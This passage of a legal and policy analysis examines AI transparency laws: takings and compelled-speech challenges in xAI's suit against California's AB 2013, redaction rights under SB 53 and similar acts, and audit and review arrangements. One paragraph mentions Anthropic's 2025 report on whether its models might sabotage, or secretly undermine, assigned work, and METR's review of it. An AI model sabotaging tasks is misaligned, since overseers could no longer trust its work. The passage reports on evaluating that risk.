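Without a filing scheme like Monsanto's, courts have two ways to decide whether a regulation takes property. A regulation that removes all economically beneficial use is a taking automatically, whatever its purpose. The Supreme Court set out this total-loss rule in 1992 in a case about beachfront lots on which the owner could no longer build. For anything less, courts apply a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978), in which the city had stopped the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building a tower above it. The test has three factors:

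- how much the regulation reduces the property's economic value;
- how far it interferes with reasonable investment-backed expectations;
- the "character" of the government's action, such as whether it resembles an outright seizure or a general rule adopted for the public good.

The city won in *Penn Central*, and governments often win under this test, so a company would much rather have the total-loss rule.

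How a judge defines the property determines whether publishing a secret counts as a total loss. A developer that has to publish its data sources can keep training on the data. It has lost part of the property's value if the property is the information, but all of it if the property is the secret.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit struck down the Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the additives in each brand of cigarette, but the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought that disclosure destroyed the property completely. The other thought that the total-loss rule applied only to land, but found a taking under *Penn Central*. Because they did not agree on the reasoning, the case gives later courts little guidance on how much disclosure is too much. According to Musser, no other court has ever struck down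 an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

The outcome also depended on how little benefit the state could show. The law's challengers had predicted a "potentially tremendous" economic loss, and the lead opinion held that a state that destroys valuable secrets should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect". xAI quotes both phrases in its own case.

### What xAI said was secret

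xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and described its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In January it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

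xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) identifies the secrets as the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods for cleaning and refining them. It explains their value with an example about legal data. Many developers might train on material from court websites, while a few use less obvious sources, such as the legal site Justia or the Government Publishing Office, and get a better model. If those few had to name their sources, rivals would go and collect the same data. The size of a dataset would help rivals find gaps in their own, and the cleaning methods would show what xAI believes improves a model. To show that it protects this information, xAI pointed to confidentiality agreements, secure storage and access limited by role and by time.

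xAI makes both kinds of takings argument in its motion. For an automatic taking, it relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken growers' property by letting union organizers onto their land. xAI argues that a law ending its right to exclude others from its secrets likewise takes its property. In the alternative, it argues that all three *Penn Central* factors favor it because it began building models in the spring of 2023 and could not have foreseen the law, its loss would be severe, and the law would mainly benefit its competitors.

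Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts the argument for an automatic taking. He knows of no company that has won a trade-secret case with it, and he thinks xAI would have to show that a required item is itself a secret, not just a clue to one. For example, a developer that has invented a rule for filtering data can report that it filters data without revealing the rule.

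If courts date expectations as the Supreme Court did in *Monsanto*, xAI's argument about expectations is strongest for its oldest and least valuable models. xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023, two months before a legislator introduced AB 2013, and Grok-2 in August 2024, while legislators were considering the bill. The governor signed it that September, so xAI knew that disclosure was coming when it released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025. However, developers reuse data, so a Grok-4 dataset could reflect choices that xAI made in 2023.

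A footnote in the motion weakens xAI's case further. As a precaution, the company had already posted a limited disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets. It feared that California would find this insufficient and demand more. Whether that fear was justified depended on the state, and in January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI noted that the attorney general had not begun enforcement or issued guidance on how much detail was required. Just before the ruling, xAI complained that California had not properly answered a court order about its enforcement plans, according to Weld (2026) in *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law*.

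### Why the judge refused to block the law

Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court for the Central District of California heard the motion on 23 February 2026 and denied it on 4 March. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found that xAI had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors' in ways that would merit protection. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry".

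According to Mondaq's commentary, OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their summaries without suing. But those summaries are too vague to show that full compliance would be harmless.

Under the ruling, a company must describe a trade secret to prove that it has one, which could reveal it. But courts let parties file sensitive evidence under seal, and xAI itself cited a protective order covering AI training data in another lawsuit. A developer could therefore show the judge a specific dataset, explain why no rival has it, and identify the line of the statute that would expose it. The ruling does not prevent xAI from doing so later in the case.

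Even a developer that proves it has a trade secret might have to disclose it first and be compensated later, as the Supreme Court ruled in Monsanto's case. xAI argues that AB 2013 provides no way to get compensation, the flaw that led a court to strike down the Massachusetts law.

xAI also argued that the law was too vague to obey, since it could not tell whether a "high-level summary" meant 100 words or 100 pages. The judge found the phrase unclear standing alone, but thought that the list of required topics after it made it clear enough. He noticed that xAI had used the supposedly mysterious word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. His conclusion was provisional here too, and he wrote that a fuller record might change it.

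### Compelled speech

xAI came closest to winning with its free-speech claim. The First Amendment protects a choice not to speak, and a law that makes a company publish facts compels it to speak. Courts apply very different tests depending on the kind of speech:

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show | Who wants it for AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that compel a particular message, outside commerce | A compelling interest, pursued by the narrowest means | xAI |
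| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech generally | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | The district court |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Compelled commercial statements that are factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, without undue burden | Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology |

A state rarely wins under strict scrutiny and usually wins under *Zauderer*, so much of the dispute is over which test applies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) includes extracts from the order, in which Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. xAI had argued that the law was really about politics, since a stated aim was to find "implicit and explicit biases" in data.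 The judge traced that language to a labor federation that supported the bill, and found nothing in the statute that would let California influence what a model produces.

The judge was inclined to think that the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Under that test he found a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from a dataset summary, but allowed that evidence might show that the summaries do little for consumers or that the state had asked for more than it needed. Very short summaries, like the ones companies have posted so far, could help xAI make that case, while longer ones would strengthen its claim that the law exposes secrets.

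### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. Its opening brief in May 2026 called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California answered in July that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announced a brief on the side of transparency, arguing that large companies control what the public can learn about these systems.

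Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of California with 28 scholars and civil-society groups, answers xAI's speech arguments. xAI told the appeals court that the summaries are not commercial speech because they do not propose a sale and xAI has no economic reason to publish them. The brief replies that accepting the second point would abolish most warning labels, since no drug company profits from listing dangerous interactions. It compares the summaries to ingredient lists, and notes that xAI's own lawyers made the same comparison at the February hearing when arguing about trade secrets.

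The two sides also disagree about earlier Ninth Circuit decisions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court ruled against a California law that made social-media companies report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. xAI says AB 2013 is similar. xAI's opponents say the social-media law made companies take positions on disputed political questions, whereas AB 2013 requires facts about data in the company's own words.

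In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report pricing information. xAI argues that *Stolfi* does not apply because those companies report to a state agency and not to the public. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology reply that the agency then publishes the information. That seems a good answer on speech, but it is weaker on takings because the Oregon agency does not publish confidential trade secrets. xAI had pointed out in its motion that Oregon officials weigh the public need for disclosure case by case, while AB 2013 has no such step.

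A three-judge panel heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and appeared skeptical of xAI, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The judges cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug pricing and climate change. The drug-pricing decision is almost certainly *Stolfi*. The climate decision probably came from the US Chamber of Commerce's challenge to California's SB 253 and SB 261, which require large companies to report greenhouse-gas emissions and climate-related financial risks. The trial judge in that case had also refused to block the laws (US District Court for the Central District of California, *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*).

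*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit had published no decision by 28 November. Judges' questions do not always predict their votes, and *Stolfi* might not last, since a request for the Supreme Court to suspend it was pending in July. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so if xAI loses, it can still try to prove its claims with evidence in the district court.

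SB 53 and the other state frontier acts would probably withstand a takings claim better than AB 2013, but they might be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. Hattingh expects them to be safer from takings claims because they aim to prevent mass deaths and let companies redact trade secrets. The speech risk arises because a company's account of how it handles catastrophic risk involves more judgment than a count of data points. A developer could argue, as X Corp. did, that the state is making it give its views on a contested category the state chose. California could answer that a safety framework mostly describes the company's own policy, and in *X Corp.* the Ninth Circuit accepted that disclosing existing policies may be commercial speech.

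### Drafting a law that can survive

Musser bases his advice to legislators mostly on *Monsanto* and *Philip Morris*. He offers it as a way to reduce risk, not as a prediction of what courts will do.

One suggestion is to avoid promising secrecy. Monsanto won only for the years in which the statute had guaranteed secrecy, so a law that says from the start when officials may publish a filing gives companies less reason to expect it. But companies will disclose less in a filing that might become public. The state frontier acts instead exempt their confidential filings from public-records laws.

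Legislators can also make disclosure a condition of something the company wants, such as a license to operate a model. *Monsanto* supports this, since the Court saw registration as a fair exchange for the data. Critics object that it violates the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which prevents a government from making people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it could refuse altogether. In disputes over building permits, the Supreme Court requires the condition to be related to the harm the building might cause, and roughly proportional to it. If courts applied the same rule here, a license could probably require safety test results but not a list of data suppliers.

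California has no such license, so its defense would be that companies accept disclosure when they choose to sell in the state. Hattingh considers this argument plausible for future models but much weaker for past ones, because AB 2013 reaches back to 2022 and a developer cannot withdraw a product it has already sold. The Supreme Court has also grown less willing to treat permission to sell as a benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a program that made growers set aside part of their raisin crop for the government, the Court distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". A state relying on *Monsanto* would therefore have to persuade judges that a frontier model is dangerous enough for permission to sell it to count as a benefit. That seems easier for a law about biological weapons than for one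 about training data.

Musser thinks a route to compensation may be the most important safeguard. The First Circuit struck down the Massachusetts law because it offered no such route, while the Supreme Court approved a system in which pesticide companies went to arbitration over the value of their data before going to court. If a disclosure law provided for an arbitration panel, courts would be unlikely to strike down the entire law and less likely to revise the panel's awards.

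Compensating developers for AI disclosures would be harder than compensating pesticide makers was, however. When the EPA used Monsanto's data to register a rival's product, the rival owed Monsanto compensation. When a developer has to publish a method on its website, any number of competitors may use it without owing anything, so the state would have to pay. To set the amount, a panel would have to estimate the method's monthly value and how many months publication saved rivals, using evidence held mostly by the developer. A legislature that had to pay these sums would have good reason to require only the disclosures the public needs.

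Musser also mentions defenses under which the government would not owe compensation. Governments can sometimes destroy property in an emergency without paying the owner, and states have traditionally had more freedom to regulate property to protect public health. He thinks requiring developers to share information about safety testing arguably extends these principles, but no court has ruled on that. Legislators could also avoid the problem by setting a numerical standard that a company can meet without publishing its methods.

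### Exemptions that become expectations

The exemptions that protect a law from takings claims today can make the law harder to strengthen later. Hattingh argues that trade-secret claims are strongest where legal expectations are well established, and that regulators will struggle to change a rule once developers have built their businesses around it. He thinks AI is new enough that lawmakers can still shape what companies can reasonably expect.

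His point applies to SB 53 and the laws modeled on it, which expressly let companies redact trade secrets. A company might invent an efficient safety test in 2027 while those laws are in force. If legislators decide in 2030 that the public needs to see such tests, and adopt something like Hattingh's proposed exception for facts about catastrophic risk, the company could argue that it relied on the earlier protection. Monsanto made that argument successfully for the data it filed between 1972 and 1978.

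*Monsanto* also limits this danger, since the Court let Congress set new terms for data filed after the law changed. Legislators in 2030 could apply a new rule to tests developed from then on, though a company that had improved an old method every year could dispute which rule covered it. Legislators today could reduce the problem by stating in the statute that the redaction right may narrow, and under what conditions, so that no developer could later claim it expected the right to stay the same.

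## Redaction rights and who checks them

The state frontier laws let developers redact what they publish, which helps the laws withstand takings claims but also lets each developer decide what to withhold from the public. California and New York give nobody outside the company a right to see the redacted passages. Illinois will give an auditor that right from 2028, though the company will choose and pay the auditor. In another industry with a similar redaction right, companies claimed secrecy in nearly every filing and dropped most of the claims that an official questioned. It therefore matters who can read the original text and what that person can do about an unjustified redaction.

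### What a developer may remove

Under SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, a frontier developer may make redactions "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The right covers both the framework and the transparency report, and smaller frontier developers have it too.

A company knows its own secrets and security systems better than any official does, but it has no special knowledge of national security, and the law doesn't require it to consult anyone who does. The cybersecurity ground for redaction covers only the developer's own systems, so a company that wants to remove a detail that would help someone attack a hospital must cite public safety instead.

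The word "necessary" is the main limit on how much a developer may redact. On a natural reading, a developer that can protect a secret by removing one phrase is not allowed to remove the whole page.

The developer must also describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published document, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". A short note, such as "name of a screening test removed; trade secret", would probably be enough. If that note would reveal the secret, the developer may write something vaguer.

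Finally, the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the clause gives no official a right to ask for it. The attorney general would have to get it through an investigation or a lawsuit. After five years the developer can delete the original, and since redactions never expire, some passages may never become public.

SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A company that knowingly mislabeled an alarming test result as a trade secret might break this rule as well as the redaction clause. But the rule excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a company can reasonably argue that almost any internal test result is a trade secret.

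### How the laws and bills compare

New York and Illinois copied California's clause almost word for word. Two federal proposals changed it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) in June and the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the July bill supplies legislative text for one part of the June draft.

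| Law or bill | Grounds for redaction | Who may see the full text without a lawsuit | Who may contest a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Nobody outside the company | The attorney general, by suing for a penalty |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Nobody outside the company, unless the state adopts a rule | The attorney general, by suing for a penalty |
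| Illinois SB 315 | Same | The yearly auditor, from 2028 | The attorney general, by suing for a penalty; the auditor may criticize a cut but not reverse it |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Same, but without the word "necessary" | No copy goes to the government; federally licensed auditors check compliance | The US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in, by suing |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Same as the draft, plus the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" | The Commerce Department, which receives a copy, and outside auditors | Same as the draft |

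None of these texts sets up a procedure for challenging a redaction. An attorney general would have to argue in court that a document with too many cuts is not the "compliant document" the law requires. In New York and Illinois, large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers can also redact but face no such penalty for abusing that right. The two federal texts also let a court issue an injunction, which could require a company to publish the missing passage.

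New York's act originally went further and required developers to give the state their unredacted safety protocol on request, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The amendments dropped that duty. However, the text from the New York State Senate lets the new state office consider further reporting rules, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office." The office could therefore ask for full copies without a new statute, although a developer would probably dispute whether the rule could cover passages that the act lets developers redact.

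The federal texts loosen some parts of California's clause and tighten others. Neither requires a redaction to be "necessary", so a developer would only have to show that it made the redaction to protect one of the listed interests. But neither lets the developer shorten its explanation because the explanation is sensitive, and both let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a justification. Such standards would address one of Hattingh's complaints, that the state bills don't specify what makes a justification sufficient.

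The FRONTIER Act's additional ground for redaction, "risk-prevention mechanisms", could matter much more. Safeguards are one of the main subjects of a safety framework, and developers are already allowed to redact details that would help an attacker get past them. The new ground would mostly help companies withhold descriptions of safeguards that are neither secret nor dangerous to publish. In return, the Commerce Department would receive the unredacted document, so at least one outside reader could see whether a company had used the ground to hide that it had few safeguards.

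Either federal proposal could replace the state clauses. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft could override all three state frontier acts. The draft's transparency section would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

Hattingh describes a proposed federal liability law that is stricter than any of these. To be protected from lawsuits under it, a developer would have to publish certain information, and could redact a trade secret only if it was "unrelated to the safety" of the product. That is close to the public-interest exception he wants in the state laws, but it would bind only companies that chose that protection.

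### One paragraph, redacted three ways

An invented example shows how much depends on the company's judgment. Suppose that a developer writes this paragraph for its own records:

> We tested whether the model helps people without laboratory training plan a procedure that the maker of a biological weapon would need. Sixty volunteers worked for two weeks, half with the model and half with only a search engine. Experts scored their plans out of 100. The model group averaged 61 and the search group 38, a gap of 23 points, which is above our threshold of 20 for extra safeguards. Most of the gap came from step four, where the model corrected a common error. A ten-minute automated test, in which the model repairs scrambled knitting patterns, had predicted this result. We added a filter that cut the gap to 6 points, but it still misses requests that a user spreads over several conversations.

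A fair redaction removes three details:

> We tested whether the model helps people without laboratory training plan a procedure needed to make a biological weapon. Sixty volunteers worked for two weeks, half with the model and half with only a search engine. Experts scored their plans out of 100. The model group averaged 61 and the search group 38, a gap of 23 points, which is above our threshold of 20 for extra safeguards. Most of the gap came from [one step; public safety]. A ten-minute automated test [method; trade secret] had predicted this result. We added a filter, which cut the gap to 6 points. It still misses [one kind of request; public safety, until we fix it].

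Readers can still see that the model crossed the company's threshold and that the company's response worked but left a weakness. They can't see the name of the cheap test, but the trial with volunteers supports the conclusion without it.

A company that would rather not discuss the result could publish this instead:

> We tested whether the model helps people without laboratory training plan [procedure; public safety]. [Study design; trade secret.] [Results and threshold; trade secret and national security.] We added a filter [performance; cybersecurity] and judge the remaining risk acceptable.

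The company could justify every cut by arguing that the study design shows how it runs trials and that the score shows roughly how capable its model is. A rival's sales staff might make use of the 23-point gap, but its engineers would do nothing differently after learning of it. The cuts also keep the reader from learning that the model crossed the threshold.

Both published versions carry the label "trade secret". Readers cannot tell from the published text alone which company used the label honestly, though someone with the originals could check in a few minutes.

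The company can also write "our tests found that the model offers limited help with biological tasks" and redact nothing, which leaves it with no redaction to justify. A transparency report need only summarize results, even in New York, where the requirement to describe things "in detail" applies to the framework rather than the report. Hattingh similarly notes that developers have considerable freedom to decide what to include and how to frame it. A strict check on redactions alone could encourage companies to write vaguely, so the rules on redaction and on the content of summaries need to work together.

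### A challenge procedure

Courts rule on doubtful trade-secret claims only when somebody sues, so Hattingh objects that a law with no way to test those claims treats a developer's redactions as "presumptively valid". He was writing in September 2025 about bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois. All but California's let state officials request the unredacted document, though none specified what officials could do with it. New York and Illinois removed that access before finalizing their bills, so his criticism fits the enacted laws better than it fit the bills.

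He proposes a review with four steps:

1. The developer sends its redactions and the reasons for them to the attorney general.
2. The attorney general compares each claim with the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can argue its case and propose another way of disclosing the information.
4. The developer publishes the corrected document.

Legislators could make review of redactions optional or mandatory, set how strong a company's evidence must be, or assign the review to an independent body. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' fracking rules already require companies to defend their trade-secret claims if the government challenges them. Under the federal chemical rules, the public can also petition the government to bring a challenge.

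The cost of reviewing redactions looks manageable, though developers are likely to object to the expense and delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six large developers each publish five documents a year with 20 redactions in each. Checking all 600 redactions at four hours each would take 2,400 hours, which is less than two people's work for a year. It would be harder to find reviewers who can tell whether a testing method is new. The state might need outside experts, many of whom work for the companies or hope to.

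Delay is a better objection to reviewing redactions before publication. If a company had to wait for approval, either its model would launch late or customers would use the model for months without a report. Reviewing redactions after publication lets the company publish a redacted report on time, but the public goes without the redacted passages during any dispute. A developer might replace its model before a nine-month dispute ended. Officials could reduce the harm by reviewing redactions of test results before redactions of methods.

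A review would also put unredacted documents in a government office, which would create a risk of theft. Officials could instead read them on the company's premises, as Illinois auditors may have to do, but this would slow the review and make it harder to bring in experts.

### What happened when nobody checked

Chemical companies provide the best-known record of over-claiming confidentiality. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the EPA before it makes a new chemical, and it can mark information in the notice as confidential. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, reported that about 95% of these notices contained some information claimed as confidential. The EPA could challenge claims but said it lacked the staff to challenge many. It challenged about 14 a year, and the companies withdrew nearly all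 of the challenged claims.

Neither figure measures how many claims were false. A notice counts toward the 95% if it contains even one confidential item, which might well be a real secret. The EPA presumably chose the 14 claims because they looked weak, so the high rate of withdrawal is weak evidence about the rest. The GAO cited a 1992 EPA study that found extensive problems with inappropriate claims, but the EPA had no current count.

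The withdrawals do reveal a problem with incentives. A company that could simply drop a bad claim when somebody questioned it lost nothing by making the claim. Fines change this calculation only if they are likely enough. Suppose that hiding an embarrassing passage is worth $200,000 to a developer and that the fine for an improper cut is $1 million. Ignoring harm to its reputation, the developer gains by hiding the passage unless it thinks the chance of a fine is above 20%:

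chance at which hiding stops paying = value of hiding ÷ fine = $200,000 ÷ $1,000,000

Since officials in California and New York cannot routinely see what a company has redacted, the chance of detection is probably far lower than that. Hiding an embarrassing result at launch could also be worth much more than $200,000 to a company with billions of dollars in revenue. If it were worth more than the fine, the fine would not deter the company even if detection were certain.

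Since Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, companies have had to justify most confidentiality claims when they make them. The EPA must generally review claims that hide a chemical's identity, plus at least a quarter of the others, within 90 days. Most protection lapses after ten years unless the company renews it. The law gives little protection to information from health and safety studies, except for details that would reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions of a mixture.

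Several of these rules would suit AI. Reviewing one in four of the 600 hypothetical claims above would take only 600 hours. An expiry date would also help, though ten years is much too long for a field where companies replace their models within months. A claim protecting an unrepaired weakness in a filter could expire when the company retires the model, while a claim protecting a testing method might reasonably last a few years.

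Frontier developers are few and journalists read their reports closely, whereas few people outside the industry ever looked at a chemical notice. A heavily redacted AI report would attract attention, which should discourage the worst abuses. But the AI laws are weaker than the old chemicals law in one respect. The EPA saw the information that companies kept from the public, so its scientists could still act on it, whereas California does not see the redacted passages of an AI framework.

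Securities law is a second comparison. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must file important contracts but may black out some terms. Until 2019, a company generally had to give the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the full text and ask for permission. Since then, companies have been able to redact most such terms without applying first. The SEC thus moved from something like Hattingh's review to something like SB 53, except that its staff can still ask for the full text. Unlike the state AI laws, the SEC's rules also still bar companies from redacting material information, meaning information important to a reasonable investor.

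Boone, Floros and Johnson, in *Redacting proprietary information at the initial public offering* (2016), found that almost 40% of companies going public redacted something from their filings, even under the stricter rules. Most may have had good reason. The companies that redacted also tended to sell their shares at a larger discount to their first-day trading price, which suggests that investors wanted a lower price because information was missing.

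That cost discourages needless secrecy in the stock market, but it works poorly for AI safety. An investor who dislikes a redaction can pay less for the shares, while someone who might die in a biological attack has no similar way to penalize the company. A customer who wants help with coding may not care what the company removed from the biology section. Large business customers and insurers might care, because they could share the liability if something went wrong.

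### Reviewers who read the original

Outside reviewers can check redactions without publishing the redacted material. They read the full and redacted versions and report whether the cuts change the conclusion. Their usefulness depends on who chooses them, who pays them and what they may publish.

#### Voluntary reviews

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage, meaning by secretly undermining the work people gave them. It removed some passages from the public version but let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the report without those cuts. METR published its own review, which agreed with the overall conclusion but criticized parts of the argument.

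Anthropic chose METR and decided what to show it. But METR's policy is not to take payment from developers for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. It also signed a separate document, which readers could compare with Anthropic's. This is stronger evidence than a company's own assurance. However, a reviewer that needs a developer's permission to see the next report has some reason to soften its criticism of this one.

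Anthropic added a similar check to its Responsible Scaling Policy in the version that took effect in February 2026. It now publishes regular Risk Reports on its models. For sufficiently capable models, it has committed to appoint expert reviewers without major conflicts of interest, show them the reports with few or no redactions, and let them comment publicly. Anthropic decides which reviewers qualify and can rewrite the policy, as it did in February when it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

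#### Audits under Illinois law

Illinois will require yearly outside audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, the auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the section that contains the redaction clause, so an auditor could report that a redaction was unnecessary. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may pay the auditor but may not tie the fee to the findings.

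Hattingh doubts that auditors will do this well. He thinks a private firm chosen by the developer, with a job much broader than reading redactions, may have neither the interest nor the expertise to settle a disputed trade-secret claim. Part of the problem is that an auditor needs to know what other companies already do to judge whether a method is secret. An auditor with several developers as clients might know this, but would owe each of them confidentiality.

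The developer also controls what the public learns, since it publishes the findings and may redact the auditor's report. If the auditor explains why a trade-secret claim is weak, that passage might describe the supposed secret, giving the developer a reason to remove it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* confirms that state officials, like the public, receive the redacted report. The act exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public-records requests, though it does not require developers to hand one over. The exemption would protect a report that officials obtained in a lawsuit.

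Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency raised concerns that lawmakers addressed with amendments. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect proprietary information. Didech, a legislator, said that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the audits. Accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but it is less certain whether they can judge a biological test.

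Few people have the necessary expertise, and they often move between companies, research groups and government. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report on SB 53, by November 2026 one had joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California office that receives developers' filings. A strict rule against past connections would therefore leave few qualified auditors, while a loose one would let people review companies they might soon work for. These moves do not show that the report was biased.

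The Illinois audits should affect users elsewhere, because a company normally has one framework for all its customers. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws together a de facto national standard.

#### Federal licensing

The FRONTIER Act would keep a yearly audit like the one in Illinois and add a stronger check for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the assessor would send a report to the department and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. The company could impose security rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect its secrets, and the assessor would have to record any material limits on what it saw.

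Although companies would choose their own assessors from the licensed firms, the bill also gives assessors a reason to be strict. An assessor could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to a similar plan in the June draft, though Roll Call reports that it supported the effort in general. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, as warning that an "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets at risk. His worry is reasonable if an auditor takes files away, since an auditor with several clients would be an attractive target for thieves, but it is weaker if the auditor only reads them on the premises.

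#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. An evaluator who works alongside the company's staff can notice a test that was never written into the report, which an auditor could not find by comparing the published and unpublished versions.

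No statute sets the terms of these arrangements, so each company can settle them by contract and change them later. The arrangements compare with the others as follows:

| Reviewer | Who chooses | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | Who publishes the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, on the 2025 sabotage report | Anthropic | METR takes no fee from developers | The report without the public version's cuts | METR |
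| Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic | Left to Anthropic and the reviewer | A version with few or no redactions | The reviewers comment publicly |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Unredacted documents and other necessary records, perhaps only on the premises | The developer, with redactions |
| Licensed assessor under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a federal list | The developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The assessor reports to the Commerce Department and the developer |
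| Embedded evaluator | The company, by contract | Left to the contract | Left to the contract | Left to the contract |

The most important contract term for redactions is whether an evaluator may say publicly that a redacted passage would change a reader's view of the danger, without revealing the passage. A company that redacts honestly has little to fear from such a statement. If an evaluator said that the biology section of a report omitted an important result, a competitor would learn nothing about how to build a model, but the attorney general would know which document to request.

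## Summaries in place of raw evaluations and training details

With summary disclosure, a developer publishes a conclusion or a general description and keeps the underlying tests, answers and datasets private. This protects secrets well, but unlike redactions, omissions from a summary aren't visible to readers. They have to trust that the developer did the work it describes, didn't drop inconvenient results, set its standard in advance, and drew a conclusion the results support.

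### Twelve categories and an undefined phrase

AB 2013, now *Civil Code section 3111* of the California Civil Code, lists twelve items that a developer's "high-level summary" of its training data must cover, but does not define that phrase. It exempts a few systems, including those that developers build for national security and offer only to federal bodies. The short statement that OpenAI posted answers the items like this:

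| What the statute asks for | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, users and human trainers; no names |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help it understand language and the world |
| Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
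| Whether any data has copyright, trademark or patent protection | Some "may be protected by copyright" |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | It accesses some data through partners |
| Whether they include personal information | Some "may" |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Some "may" |
| Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why | It uses "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
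| When it collected the data | From about 2018, and still collecting |
| When it first used the datasets | 2021 |
| Whether it used synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI touches on every item, but several of its answers would fit almost any AI company. Under the statute, OpenAI must say whether the data includes personal information, and "may include" doesn't answer that question.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) analyzed a June version of the bill that would have required developers to publish sample values from their data, describe any cleaning, and give the dates when they first and last used each dataset. The final law drops the sample values and last-use dates, and developers need only disclose whether they cleaned the data and for what purpose, not how. The change on cleaning matters for trade secrets because xAI later told a court that it needed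 to protect its cleaning methods, among other things.

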